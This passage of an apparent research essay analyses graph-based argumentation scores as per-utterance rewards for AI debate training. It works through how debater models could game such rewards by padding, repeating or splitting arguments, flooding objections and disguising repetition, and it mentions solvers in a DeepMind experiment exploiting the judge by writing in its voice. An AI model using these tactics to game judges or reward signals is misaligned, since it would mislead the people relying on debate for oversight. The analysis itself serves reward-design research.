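Four smaller models averaged 59.2% when they answered directly, 59.4% when they wrote and judged their own arguments, and 67.6% when they wrote the arguments and the 70B model judged them. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the stronger judge, which would have been right more often if it had answered the questions without their arguments. Debate training can't rely on this kind of gain because it can't assume that the judge knows more than the debaters.

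Replies to arguments distinguish a debate from a list of pros and cons, but adding them lowered accuracy. When Wadhwa and colleagues gave each argument a supporter and an attacker, average accuracy across all five models fell from 69.0% to 56.3%, not far above chance. The earlier method by Freedman and colleagues, which they ran for comparison, rose from 64.7% to 65.7%. Wadhwa and colleagues don't explain the drop. It may be that when an argument has only one supporter and one attacker, one of them wins and the other loses, and a single wrong verdict deep in the tree can shift everything above it. Whatever the cause, a method that loses this much accuracy at the second level is a poor fit for a debate of five or ten turns.

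### A reward needs more than consistency

Of the three targets, only consistency between judges has solid support so far. Models agree far more about GRASP rankings than about direct ones, and a less noisy reward would speed up learning. But if all six judges wrongly thought that b2 had nothing to do with a2, they would produce the same wrong graph and scores, and a debater could exploit that shared error more reliably than random ones.

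Fixed rules show no sign of predicting what persuades people, and the evidence that learned rules do so comes from only ten debates. The scores carry some information about truth, but it comes from a model's assessment of the arguments. Asking the model directly about the claim usually works at least as well.

This doesn't rule out a useful reward, because in all of these truth experiments one model wrote both sides and wasn't rewarded for misleading anyone. In a real debate, an opponent looks for flaws and adds them to the graph, which might make the arrows more informative than in these experiments. The DeepMind team's transcripts could be used to test this, since they contain solutions and critiques of mathematics problems with known answers. Researchers could turn them into graphs, score the solutions with several rules, and check whether any score separates correct solutions from wrong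 ones better than the judge's votes did. Early and late transcripts would be worth testing separately, because the critics' behaviour changed so much during training.

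## From a graph score to a reward for each utterance

A semantics assigns a strength to every argument in a finished graph, but debate training needs a reward for each utterance. Several methods can convert strengths into rewards, and they can give very different results. On the same graph of the bridge debate, with the same semantics, Alice's false statement about the inspection report can earn her a reward anywhere from 0.04 to 0.25, depending on the method.

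### Four ways to pay an utterance

The simplest option is a strength reward, which equals the utterance's own strength in the final graph. The other three options reward an utterance for its effect on the root claim. Here σ(G) is the strength of the root claim in graph G, and x is the utterance.

- The step reward is the change in the root claim's strength at the moment the debater speaks: σ(graph after x) − σ(graph before x).
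- The deletion reward compares the final graph G with the same graph without x and its arrows: σ(G) − σ(G without x).
- The Shapley reward builds the graph up from the root claim in every possible order, notes how much the root claim changes when x joins, and averages those changes.

Alice earns these three amounts as they stand. Bob earns them with the sign reversed, because he gains when the root claim weakens.

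Deletion and Shapley rewards already exist in argumentation theory as ways of explaining a result. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, define a contribution function as a measure of how much one argument contributes to the final strength of another. Their removal-based function is the deletion reward. Their Shapley-based function borrows a formula from game theory that divides the winnings of a team among its members. With n utterances besides the root claim, it is

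Σ |X|! × (n − |X| − 1)! / n! × (σ(X with x) − σ(X)),

where the sum runs over every set X of the other utterances, and σ(X) is the root claim's strength when only the utterances in X are present.

The table shows all four applied to the bridge debate under DF-QuAD, with every base score set to 0.5. The last three columns are for Alice's side.

| Utterance | Strength | Step | Deletion | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
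| b1 (inspectors found a crack) | 0.375 | −0.25 | −0.1875 | −0.208 |
| a2 (the report concerned another bridge) | 0.25 | +0.125 | +0.0625 | +0.042 |
| b2 (the serial number matches) | 0.5 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | −0.021 |
| a3 (the bridge passed a load test) | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Sum | – | +0.0625 | +0.0625 | +0.0625 |

The step rewards follow from the root claim's successive scores during the debate, which were 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.5625. For the deletion rewards, we recompute the graph after each deletion. Without b1, neither a2 nor b2 has a path to the root claim, so the root claim keeps only a3's support and rises to 0.75. The deletion value of b1 is therefore 0.5625 − 0.75 = −0.1875. Without a2, b1 returns to 0.5 and cancels a3, so the root claim falls to 0.5. Without b2, the root claim rises to 0.625, and without a3 it falls to 0.3125.

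The deletion values add up to the root claim's total change of 0.0625 only by coincidence. If we raise the base score of b2 to 0.8, the root claim rises by 0.025 to 0.525, but the deletion values sum to −0.05. Kampik and colleagues give a smaller example in which one argument attacks the root claim and another supports the attacker, as if Bob had added that a second team confirmed the crack. The root claim falls by 0.375, but the two deletion values sum to −0.5 because part of the fall depends on both arguments and is counted in full for each. Of the functions Kampik and colleagues study, only the Shapley version always gives values that add up to the total change.

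All four rewards are positive for a2, Alice's false statement, because it keeps some of its strength after Bob refutes it. A different semantics could reduce the reward to zero, but probably not below it. In *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet (2022) state a general result for the h-categorizer on attack-only debates. Replying to an argument that counts against the root claim makes the root claim stronger, whatever further exchange the reply provokes, so Alice is better off replying even if the exchange goes badly for her.

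Training can still discourage a2, because it favors replies that earn more than the alternatives. A lie that earns 0.0625 becomes less common if an honest reply to the same objection would have earned 0.1. In the bridge debate, though, the crack is real, so Alice may have no honest reply that earns a reward.

### What each reward encourages

The strength reward pays for being left alone. If Bob remarked that many commuters use the bridge, the remark would have no arrows, nobody would bother to attack it, and it would earn its full base score of 0.5. His report of the crack earns only 0.375. Averaging over a debater's utterances doesn't solve this, since the remark about commuters would also raise Bob's average, from 0.4375 to 0.458. (Alice's average happens to be 0.4375 as well, so the debate is a tie.)

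An argument's strength depends on the arrows that point at it, so b1 would earn the same reward if it attacked nothing. Bob still has some reason to refute Alice, because b2 raises b1's strength from 0.25 to 0.375. But he has no direct reason to say anything about whether the bridge is safe.

The step reward does give him one immediately. Its effect depends on how the training uses it. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with all the reward that follows. For a2, this is 0.125 − 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125, which is the final strength of the root claim, 0.5625, minus its strength just before Alice spoke, 0.25. Alice's reply can't change the 0.25, so only the final strength matters when training compares her possible replies. An undiscounted step reward therefore amounts to an outcome reward with a graph in place of the judge.

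Training could credit each utterance separately by counting only the immediate change in the graph score. The reward for a2 would then be 0.125, set before Bob can answer it, and Bob's reward for exposing it would be half as much. A debater trained this way would learn to say things that look good for one turn.

Rewarding immediate changes also penalises foresight. Suppose Bob mentions the matching serial number together with the crack, before Alice has claimed that the report is about another bridge. The serial number changes nothing at that point, so its step reward is zero. If the graph includes the attack on a2 once Alice makes her claim, that claim is worth only 0.0625 to her instead of 0.125, but Bob gets no credit for the reduction. The deletion reward for b2 is the same in either order.

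Deletion therefore seems to better describe what an utterance did in a finished debate, but it can undervalue arguments that duplicate each other's effect. Suppose two of Bob's objections each have a strength of 1, and the root claim has a base score of 0.5. Either objection alone would reduce the root claim to 0, so deleting one changes nothing, and both receive a reward of 0. The step reward would give 0.5 to whichever came first, and the Shapley reward would give 0.25 to each.

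Deletion also holds the rest of the debate fixed, although the debate would have gone differently without the deleted utterance. If Alice had not said a2, Bob would not have needed to spend his turn on b2, and he might have raised a second objection to the root claim instead. An objection with a base score of 0.5 would have left the root claim at 0.375 instead of 0.5625. In that case, a2 was worth 0.1875 to Alice, three times its deletion value, because it kept Bob from raising the objection. Measuring this effect would require restarting the debate from that point, and graph scores were attractive partly because they avoid restarts.

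The Shapley reward equals the step reward averaged over all the orders in which the utterances could have joined the graph. This is odd for a conversation, because the formula was made for teams whose members could join in any order, whereas a reply has to come after the utterance it answers. In the bridge debate, b2 affects the root claim only if b1 and a2 are already in the graph, which is true in 8 of the 24 orders. In the other 16, b2 has nothing to refute yet, or the exchange isn't connected to the root claim. Bob's refutation therefore earns a third of 0.0625.

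The computation it needs also grows quickly with the number of utterances. A debate with 24 utterances besides the root claim has almost 17 million subsets to score. A random sample of orders gives a good estimate with much less computation, and scoring a small graph takes little compute compared with running a language model, so this is a smaller problem than giving some replies too little reward.

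None of these difficulties has a perfect solution, according to Kampik and colleagues. They test four contribution functions against a list of principles under five semantics. The functions are deletion, a variant of deletion that first removes the arrows pointing at the argument, the Shapley version, and a gradient, which measures how the root claim's score responds to a tiny change in an argument's base score. Only the Shapley version always accounts for the whole change in the root claim's score, only deletion always agrees with the effect of removing the argument, and only the gradient reliably shows whether making the argument slightly stronger would help.

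The last two can contradict each other. In one of their graphs, an argument with base score e affects the root claim through one supporter and two attackers, and the root claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × e × (1 − e). At e = 0.6, the strength is 0.38, and deleting the argument would raise it to 0.5, so a deletion reward penalises the debater who made the argument. But raising the argument's base score would also raise the root claim's strength, so the deletion reward would teach the debater to drop an argument it could have learned to improve.

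A real utterance may contain several arguments. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) extends contribution functions from single arguments to sets, and includes a Shapley version that divides the credit among sets that don't overlap. A ten-step solution could then earn one reward as a set while each step also has its own value, though the step values may not add up to the set's reward. For example, if we treat everything Alice says after a1 as one set and everything Bob says as another, the Shapley formula gives 0.281 for Alice's set and −0.219 for Bob's, while the individual values add up to 0.292 and −0.229.

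### Adding the graph to a judge's verdict

So far, the graph has replaced the judge. It could instead supplement the judge's verdict with smaller rewards during the debate, which is known as reward shaping. Shaping can go badly wrong, as in a well-known case where an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a reward for progress towards its destination and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap.

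Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called the potential, to each state. For moving from state s to state s′, pay the agent

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that training gives to a reward one step later. An agent that rides in a circle returns to the same potential and gains nothing. Adding F to the original reward leaves the best policies exactly as they were. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other reward added for moving between states has this guarantee.

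In a debate, the state is the transcript so far, and a natural potential for Alice is the root claim's current strength minus 0.5, so that she starts at zero. With γ = 1, F is then just the step reward. Adding up these rewards shows why the guarantee might hold, because the intermediate potentials cancel and leave only the final potential minus the initial one. The initial potential is the same for every debate about the question, but the final one depends on the final graph, so plain step rewards do change what Alice should aim for. She would give up some chance of winning the judge's verdict in return for a stronger root claim.

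To restore the guarantee, we have to set the potential to zero once the debate is over, whatever the graph looks like. Before a3, the root claim stands at 0.3125 and Alice's potential is −0.1875. Ending the debate returns it to zero, so a3 earns 0.1875, as would anything else she said in that turn. Her payments from the graph are then −0.25, 0.125, −0.0625 and 0.1875, which sum to zero. The graph no longer gives an advantage to the debater with the last word, because only the judge's verdict can make one final utterance earn more than another.

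The same argument applies to two-player games. Bob gets the potential with its sign reversed. Each debater's rewards from the graph add up to zero in every debate, whatever either of them says, so a strategy that was best against a particular opponent is still best against that opponent. Therefore, any equilibrium of the original game, in which neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, is still an equilibrium.

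A few conditions are easy to break by accident. Each debater's reward has to include every change in the potential, including changes the opponent causes. If Alice gained 0.125 for answering Bob's objection but lost nothing when he raised it, she could increase her total reward by making careless claims that invite objections and then answering them, much as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. The discount factor in F must match the one used in training. The program should also score each transcript once and reuse the number. If it redraws the graph and gets a slightly different score the second time, the rewards no longer cancel exactly.

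Deletion and Shapley rewards don't fit this form. Both depend on the complete graph, so a later utterance can change the reward for an earlier one. Adding either reward to the verdict can therefore change the best strategy, even though Shapley values sum to the score being divided.

The guarantee also holds when the best strategy exploits the judge's mistakes. If the best way to win is to review your own solution in the judge's voice, as solvers in the DeepMind experiment learned to do, it is still the best way after shaping. At most, the graph could guide the debaters towards better habits early in training, and one might stop before they found the hack.

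Even that benefit depends on the training method. The DeepMind procedure compares several versions of a turn from the same transcript. If we added shaping with γ = 1, every version would receive the same total from the graph, the negative of the potential of the transcript they share, so the comparison wouldn't change. Shaping can help only when training learns from part of a debate, for example by estimating after each turn who is likely to win. The ideal potential would then be the probability of winning from that point. Root strength is a poor substitute unless it predicts the verdict, and so far the evidence that it does is weak.

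With exact shaping, flaws in the graph score can't change which strategies are best, but the score can't correct the judge's errors either. The designer could instead give the final graph weight in the total reward, which might correct some of those errors but would also give debaters a second score to game.

### Earlier agents that learned from argumentation

A few researchers combined reinforcement learning with formal argumentation before most such work used language models. Alahmari (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Argumentation*, trained an agent to play a game on a fixed graph of 16 arguments. The players take turns attacking the previous argument, and neither may repeat an argument. The agent received a reward only at the end of the game. If it won, the reward was the number of its arguments in the grounded extension.

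At first, the agent did worse than an opponent that moved at random, with an average reward of 0.85 against 1.15. It stored one value for each argument, although the same argument can win in one position and lose in another. In one position, it chose a losing argument with a stored value of 19.38 over one with a value of 2.03 that would have won. Alahmari then added the previous argument, the player and the depth of the game to the description of each position. The agent now beat the random opponent by 1.41 to 0.82, and also did better than two other scripted opponents.

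What the agent learned didn't transfer well to other graphs. Alahmari generated 50 small graphs, trained the agent on 49 and tested it on the remaining one, describing each move only by how many attackers it faced and what share of them would win immediately. The trained agent started ahead, but an agent learning from scratch soon overtook it. The reward may have been part of the problem. Because it counted accepted arguments, the agent could prefer a move with a 12.5% chance of winning over one with a 50% chance if the less likely win would get more arguments accepted. A language model also reads the text of the arguments, so it may transfer its skills more easily, but the same reward would still give it a reason to choose riskier moves.

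*Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022) used preferred semantics to generalise a small amount of human feedback for an agent that had to navigate a maze. Each of 100 random paths counted as an argument, and two paths attacked each other if they were ever more than a set distance apart, so each preferred extension was a group of similar paths. People compared pairs of individual paths, and the method applied their preferences to whole groups, which turned 100 human comparisons into 4,115.

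A reward model trained on the larger set predicted preferences with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for one trained on the original 100. With 200 human comparisons, the difference disappeared (89.3% and 89.6%), although the agent still navigated better with the extended set. When Ward and colleagues repeated the cycle, using each trained agent to produce the next set of paths, extending the preferences made the results worse. They call this surprising, and note that these runs did not use a fixed set of paths. A debate reward would face similar conditions, since the arguments change as the debaters improve. The semantics here also still depends on human judgments, which it only extends to more comparisons.

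Debate has also supplied rewards outside language. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, trained a system to choose treatments for sepsis, using the records of 18,585 patients. Two agents argued for different treatments by taking turns to reveal items from a patient's record, and a judge model saw only 6 of the 44 items. The reward for a treatment was

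(1 − λ) × medical reward + λ × debate reward,

where the medical reward reflected survival and organ function, and the debate reward depended on which treatment the judge preferred. This is a deliberate mixture, unlike potential-based shaping, and it does change the best policy. The judge favoured the treatments chosen by the resulting policies, and Sukovic and Radanovic found a trade-off between satisfying the judge and medical performance, though a policy trained on the debate reward alone remained competitive.

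The verdict came from a learned judge, so this is not evidence for graph scores, but it is useful evidence about training with opponents. Given six random items, the judge picked the clinician's actual treatment, which counted as correct, 65% of the time. When a trained agent chose the items to support that treatment, accuracy rose to nearly 90%. The team then trained adversaries to argue for the other treatment. The judge's accuracy fell to 38% when the adversary faced an agent trained without an opponent, but stayed at about 85% with agents trained through debate. As in the experiment with handwritten digits, the agents could select evidence but not make it up.

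The model by Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues comes closest to the step and deletion rewards, although its agents follow fixed rules instead of learning by reinforcement. Each agent knows some of the arguments and has its own opinion of the root claim, computed with the h-categorizer. Before speaking, it calculates how each available argument would change the root claim's public strength, and randomly picks one that would bring that strength closer to its own opinion. Afterwards, it runs a deletion test on the other agents' arguments and is more likely to adopt one that helped its side.

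Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues simulated 1,000 debates with seven agents and 20 arguments. When agents were readier to adopt each other's arguments, the outcome was closer to the result of pooling everyone's knowledge (a correlation of −0.55 between readiness and distance). Agents that knew more arguments at the start were also more satisfied with the outcome. Letting the agents vote on arguments, which changed the base scores, weakened the correlation between readiness and distance to −0.06. This small change in the scoring removed one of the main reasons to trust the outcome. The agents also could not invent arguments, and they agreed about every arrow in the graph.

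### Language models

Freedman and colleagues, who trained a model to write arguments for and against a claim, list some of this earlier work and a 2014 system by Gao and Toni that used argumentation to shape the rewards of cooperating agents in a simulated game. Freedman and colleagues' results suggest where a graph helps in training.

Two parts of the system were trained separately. One of them, based on Qwen3-8B, wrote the arguments and was trained by reinforcement learning. Under the system's reward formula, every utterance in the bridge debate, where the root claim is false and ends with a score of 0.5625, would get the same reward of 31.25 out of 100, whether it reports the crack or denies it. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from 58.5% to 59.1% on one collection of claims, and from 40.6% to 42.6% on a harder one.

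The other part assigned the base scores, and here each argument did get its own signal. DF-QuAD is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in each base score would affect the error in the claim's final strength, and adjust the scoring model accordingly. This effect is Kampik and colleagues' gradient contribution multiplied by the size of the error. In the bridge debate, the gradients are 0.5 for a3, −0.375 for b1, 0.125 for a2 and −0.125 for b2. Because the root claim is false and its strength is too high, training would lower the load test's base score fastest and raise the crack's.

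The best of the scoring models trained this way reached 67.7% and 46.0% on the two collections, without any change to the arguments. Asking the untrained model directly whether the claims were true gave 63.5% and 45.4%. The best scoring model did slightly worse with the trained writer than with the untrained one, perhaps because it had not been trained on arguments like the trained writer's. Freedman and colleagues conclude that learning the base scores is the more reliable half of the method. However, their graphs have only one layer, so no argument is a reply to another.

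More recent work builds deeper graphs from real debates but doesn't train on them. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) has a language model write arguments from the point of view of each speaker in a transcript, then uses DF-QuAD to decide which outcome the arguments favour. DebateGPT learned from debates between opposing parties, but with one reward per party. As of 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which opposing language models learned from a separate graph-based reward for each utterance.

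## Rhetorical padding

Padding means adding text or arguments that raise a score without adding relevant reasons. It worked on the judge in the DeepMind experiment, where critics won by writing more. A graph score should resist padding better because it doesn't depend on word count, but this protects only against added text, not added arguments.

Rhetorical padding is wordy style. Suppose Alice writes that the bridge "passed, with flying colours, a rigorous and comprehensive load test only last week". If the model that draws the graph ignores the extra words, this is still one argument with one arrow, and the padding doesn't raise her reward. Misra and colleagues suspect that models judging a whole debate at once confuse its structure with verbosity and tone, which is part of their case for asking about one pair of arguments at a time. Padding could still raise the reward if a model also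 reads the text to set base scores.

Other padding changes the graph itself. Alice can repeat a point in new words, or split the load test into four arguments, about its date, the weight of the lorries, the gauge readings and the engineer in charge. Bob can raise many weak objections about the paint, the signs and the age of the railings. All of this adds arguments and arrows, which many scoring rules treat just like new evidence.

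### Repeating the load test

The table shows what happens to the root claim in the bridge debate when Alice repeats a3 and every base score is 0.5. It assumes that each copy becomes a separate argument supporting a1 and that Bob attacks none of them.

| Times Alice cites the load test | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3125 | 0.422 |
| 1 | 0.5625 | 0.502 |
| 2 | 0.6875 | 0.622 |
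| 3 | 0.75 | 0.767 |
| 5 | 0.797 | 0.905 |

Under DF-QuAD, k supporters of strength 0.5 combine to 1 − 0.5^k, and the root claim's final strength is 0.8125 − 0.5^(k+1). Each copy adds half as much as the one before, so the claim stays below 0.8125 however many copies are added, as long as Bob's report of the crack keeps its strength of 0.375.

Quadratic energy has no such ceiling. It adds up the supporters, so each copy increases their margin over the attackers by 0.5. Because it also squares the margin, each early copy raises the root claim by more than the one before. The first citation raises it by 0.081 and the third by 0.144. The modified rule by Alfano and colleagues, which shrinks the margin when the total amount of argument is large, barely helps here, since five citations still bring the claim to 0.840.

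Refuting the copies is less effective than one would hope. Suppose Bob replies that the load test used only light vehicles, and the graph records this reply as an attack on every copy. Under DF-QuAD, the strength of each copy falls to 0.25. A single refuted citation leaves the root claim at 0.4375, below the neutral point, but two bring it to 0.531 and five to 0.694. Five refuted copies help Alice more than a single unanswered citation would.

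The incentive to copy also depends on how utterances are rewarded. If each utterance's reward is its own strength, every unanswered copy receives 0.5. The deletion reward, which is the difference an utterance makes to the final graph, discourages copying under DF-QuAD, where a single citation receives 0.25 but five receive 0.016 each, or 0.078 in total. Under quadratic energy, the same reward encourages copying, because one citation receives 0.081 and three receive a total of 0.433. Where the deletion reward discourages copies, it discourages corroboration equally, since three independent load tests would produce the same graph as three mentions of one test.

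Splitting an argument works like copying it if every argument gets the same base score. Four fragments of the load test would lift the root claim to 0.781 under DF-QuAD. Each fragment would need a base score of only 0.159 for the four together to have the same effect as the original argument. Rago and colleagues avoid the problem for arguments with several premises. They give each of n premises the nth root of the argument's base score and multiply the results, so an argument with a base score of 0.5 starts at 0.5 however many premises it has. This works only if the model that draws the graph recognises the four fragments as parts of one argument, and Alice can write them in separate turns so that they look independent.

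### Flooding the root claim with attacks

Under the h-categorizer, three unattacked objections of full strength reduce the root claim's strength to 1/4. Even if Alice answers every objection, the claim's strength can still fall, since two refuted objections lower it as much as one unanswered objection. The max-based rule keeps the root claim's strength at 1/2 no matter how many objections Bob adds.

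Under Dung's semantics, extra support does not help Alice's claim, but a single unanswered attack is enough to reject it. If Bob raises five objections and Alice has room for four replies, he wins, even if the fifth objection is weak. One reply can answer several objections, but only if the graph has an arrow from it to each of them. Even if Alice answers everything, the model that draws the graph may omit an arrow. If it omits one reply in ten, independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten objections appears unanswered.

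Bob can also repeat an objection that Alice has already refuted. In graphs where arguments can attack only earlier ones, her old reply can't attack the new copy. Unless she repeats the reply, the copy is accepted and the root claim is out, so the debater who repeats last wins.

Some rules limit the damage from a flood of attacks by weakening every attack, which is a poor solution. In Potyka's example, an argument and its attackers all have a base score of 0.9. Dividing quadratic energy's margin between support and attack by five makes the rule more cautious. A single attacker then lowers the argument only to 0.873, so even a good objection has almost no effect, but ten attackers still lower it to 0.213 and a hundred to 0.004.

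### How much should number count?

Theorists usually treat the balance between the number and the quality of attackers as a design choice. Doder, Amgoud and Vesic, in *Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation*, control it with a single parameter α, which is unrelated to the α in PageRank:

s(a) = τ(a) / (1 + (Σ s(b)^α)^min(1, 1/α)).

At α = 1, this is the weighted h-categorizer. The rule approaches the max-based rule as α grows, and a rule that only counts attackers as α approaches 0. One of their examples compares two houses. The first faces two objections, each attacked by three unanswered arguments, and the second faces one unanswered objection. At α = 0.5, the case for each house scores 0.5. At α = 2, the first house scores 0.659 and the second stays at 0.5.

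In debate training, α determines how many weak objections it takes to match a strong one. Matching one objection of strength 1 takes 10^α objections of strength 0.1, which is ten under the h-categorizer (α = 1), a hundred at α = 2 and a thousand at α = 3. Doder and colleagues prove that for any group of equally strong objections and any smaller group whose members share a higher strength, exactly one value of α makes the two groups equivalent. For example, six objections of strength 0.2 match two of strength 0.5 when α is about 1.2.

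A person choosing a house has little reason to invent objections, so α can reflect how that person weighs evidence. Debaters respond to the reward, and a language model can easily write a hundred weak objections, which favours a high α. However, a high α undervalues independent evidence. If three inspection teams each find a different crack, the three reports together should count for more than one report, but at α = 2 they count for only 1.7 times as much, and under the max-based rule the second and third reports add nothing. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) describes a rule at the other extreme, counting semantics, which scores an argument by counting its attackers and defenders and would be easy to exploit with padding.

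Even under the max-based rule, Bob has a reason to flood the debate with objections if the base scores are noisy, because only his strongest objection counts and each extra one is another chance at a high score. If a scoring model gave each objection a random base score between 0 and 1, the highest of n scores would average n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one objection and 0.9 for nine. The rule therefore suits debates where base scores are reliable or all the same, and where one good reason is usually decisive.

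### Padding an average

ArgRank, the method by Bricman and colleagues, averages each party's scores, which in effect penalizes each additional utterance. If Alice's k utterances hold a share T of the total score, another one raises her rating only if it multiplies T / (1 − T) by more than (k + 1) / k. In the bridge debate, her three utterances hold 61.3% of the total, so a fourth has to raise her share above 67.9% to improve her rating.

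We can test this with the same weights as before, 0 for an attack, 1 for support and 0.5 for anything neutral.

| Alice's fourth utterance | Alice's rating |
|---|---|
| None | 0.514 |
| A claim that both of Bob's utterances contradict | 0.493 |
| A remark unrelated to everything else | 0.515 |
| A copy of a3, with neutral weights between the two | 0.524 |
| A copy of a3, with full support between the two | 0.541 |

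Adding an utterance that the opponent contradicts lowers Alice's average enough that she loses the debate, while adding an irrelevant remark makes almost no difference. Adding a copy of a3 helps her because it supports a1 again. Identical sentences imply each other, so ArgRank rewards repetition more when the inference model is better at recognising it.

For long debates, Bricman and colleagues suggest scoring only each party's last few utterances. This would give a debater another reason to pad. With enough copies of a3, Alice could push her refuted statement about the report out of the average.

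### Discounting repeats

The more direct solution is to count a repeated point only once. In *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments*, Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues consider online debates in which one person posts similar arguments under several false names. They accept that repetition can persuade people but think a good rule should ignore it.

Merging similar arguments before scoring the graph is the obvious approach to padding, but it can lose detail. In an online debate about immortality, one objection was that nobody has lived to 150 and another was that everyone in history has died. The reply that a tiny chance is still a chance answers the second objection better, but merging the two would count the reply against both.

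Amgoud and colleagues instead keep the arguments separate and adjust the h-categorizer. Their best version ranks the attackers from strongest to weakest and counts each one only to the extent that it adds something new to the stronger ones. If two attackers have a similarity of 0.9, only a tenth of the weaker one counts, and an attacker that adds nothing new has no effect. In the immortality debate, using similarities they chose for illustration, the disputed claim's score rises from 0.324 to 0.416.

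Their other two versions average similar attackers, and a debater could exploit that. Suppose Bob has an objection of strength 1, and Alice pretends to concede it by restating it in a weaker form, with a strength of 0.15. If the rule treats the two as identical, the total attack falls from 1 to 0.575, and the strength of her claim rises from 0.5 to 0.635. Averaging is a bad idea when an opponent can supply the weaker copy, though it may make sense when base scores come from readers' votes, as Amgoud and colleagues suggest.

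Amgoud and David (2021) generalize the approach in *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*. Their rule reduces the strengths of similar attackers, combines them, and then applies the result to the target's base score. They also revise monotonicity so that an extra attacker must weaken its target only if it is dissimilar to the existing ones. In their example, three arguments attack the same target. Two are identical, and the third has a similarity of r to both. The ordinary h-categorizer gives the target a strength of 1/4, while the adjusted rule gives it 1/(3 − r), or 0.4 when r is 0.5.

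These papers deal only with attacks, but we can apply the same discount to supporters under DF-QuAD. If Alice's second mention of the load test has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, it raises the root claim's strength from 0.5625 to 0.575, compared with 0.6875 without the discount. If she rewords it and the measured similarity drops to 0.3, the strength rises to 0.65.

Training would encourage debaters to repeat an argument in wording that hides the repetition. The two identical arguments in Amgoud and David's example cite "Better living standards for all" and "Improving quality of life", which have no words in common. A measure based on shared words would miss the repetition, so the measure has to recognise meaning, which makes it another model that debaters can learn to fool. It can also mistake different arguments for the same one. Amgoud and colleagues warn that a very small change in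 wording can make a large difference in meaning, and the measure may treat reports of cracks in girder 4 and girder 14 as the same report. Both papers take the similarities as given, so they don't show how well their rules would work against a debater trying to evade them.

Comparing arguments in pairs isn't always enough. Amgoud and colleagues describe two groups of three arguments in which every pair shares one premise, although one group uses six different premises and the other uses seven. They therefore measure how much each argument adds to a whole set. This matters because a debater can recombine a few facts into many arguments, such as twenty different arguments from six facts taken three at a time.

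Discounting suits rules that combine the strengths of all attackers or supporters, such as the h-categorizer, DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. For ArgRank, merging exact repeats before running PageRank would return Alice's rating from 0.541 to 0.514. Amgoud and colleagues consider similarity irrelevant to Dung's semantics, where one successful attacker is enough to defeat an argument. Merging would still prevent Bob from reviving a refuted objection by repeating it, because Alice's original reply would attack the merged argument.

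### Limits and charges

A simpler defence is to limit how many arguments each debater can make. DebateGPT's training did this in effect by fixing the number of rounds in advance, so debaters could choose only what to say in each round.

Limits on the number of arguments work best under Dung's semantics, provided that Alice may make at least as many replies as Bob may make objections. If Bob has four real defects to report but room for only three, he loses little, because one surviving objection is enough to win. Under rules that add up evidence, leaving out the fourth defect weakens his case. A limit also does little against padding under DF-QuAD, because the first few copies bring most of the gain. Two mentions of the load test already raise the strength of the false root claim to 0.6875. Under any rule, the limit has to apply to arguments in the graph rather than to turns, since one turn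 can contain a dozen objections. A tight limit may also leave no room for the intermediate steps that a subtle objection needs.

A fixed penalty for each utterance can deter useful replies along with repetition, even though it seems more flexible. Suppose that, in the bridge debate, the penalty is subtracted from the step reward, which is the change in the root claim's strength when a debater speaks. Under DF-QuAD, Alice's third mention of the load test earns 0.0625, exactly what Bob earns for b2, the reply that exposes her false statement. Any penalty high enough to deter the third mention also deters b2. The problem is worse under quadratic energy, where even her fifth mention earns 0.05 and b2 earns only 0.009.

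Exempting replies from the penalty would protect b2, but debaters could then present new points as replies to old ones. The exact shaping described in the previous section needs no penalty, because its rewards from the graph sum to zero however many utterances a debater makes.

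## Circular support

Repeating an argument can raise a score because each copy counts as another reason. Two different arguments can also raise each other's scores if each supports the other. This circular support takes only two utterances. Suppose Alice defends the load test by citing two workers. The first says that the second was at the test and is reliable (w1), the second says the same about the first (w2), and nothing else supports either.

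### What two arguments gain from each other

Under DF-QuAD with base scores of 0.5, each worker's argument has one supporter and no attackers, so its strength must satisfy s = 0.5 + 0.5s, whose only solution is s = 1. A program that starts from the base scores gets 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1. With a base score of τ, the equation becomes s = τ + (1 − τ)s, and the solution is still 1 for any τ above 0. Even two arguments with base scores of 0.01 approach full strength, though more slowly.

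Quadratic energy is more restrained. Its equation is s = 0.5 + 0.5 × s² / (1 + s²), which gives about 0.648.

For PageRank, suppose Bob has also made two utterances, which are neutral towards everything. We use ArgRank's weights of 1 for support and 0.5 for neutral. Each worker's argument then passes half of its outgoing score to the other worker's and a quarter to each of Bob's utterances, while each of Bob's divides its outgoing score equally among the other three. If a is the score of each worker's argument and b the score of each of Bob's utterances, then

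a = 0.15/4 + 0.85 × (a/2 + 2b/3), with 2a + 2b = 1.

This gives a = 0.281, so the workers hold about 56% of the total and Bob's utterances 44%.

The table gives our own calculations for w1, including the case where w2 supports w1 but gets no support in return.

| Rule | No support | Support from w2 only | Mutual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.648 |
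| PageRank | 0.25 | 0.278 | 0.281 |

The middle column shows how much w1 gains from w2's own strength. The rest of the gain is w1's strength returning to it through w2. Under DF-QuAD, this returned strength is half of the gain.

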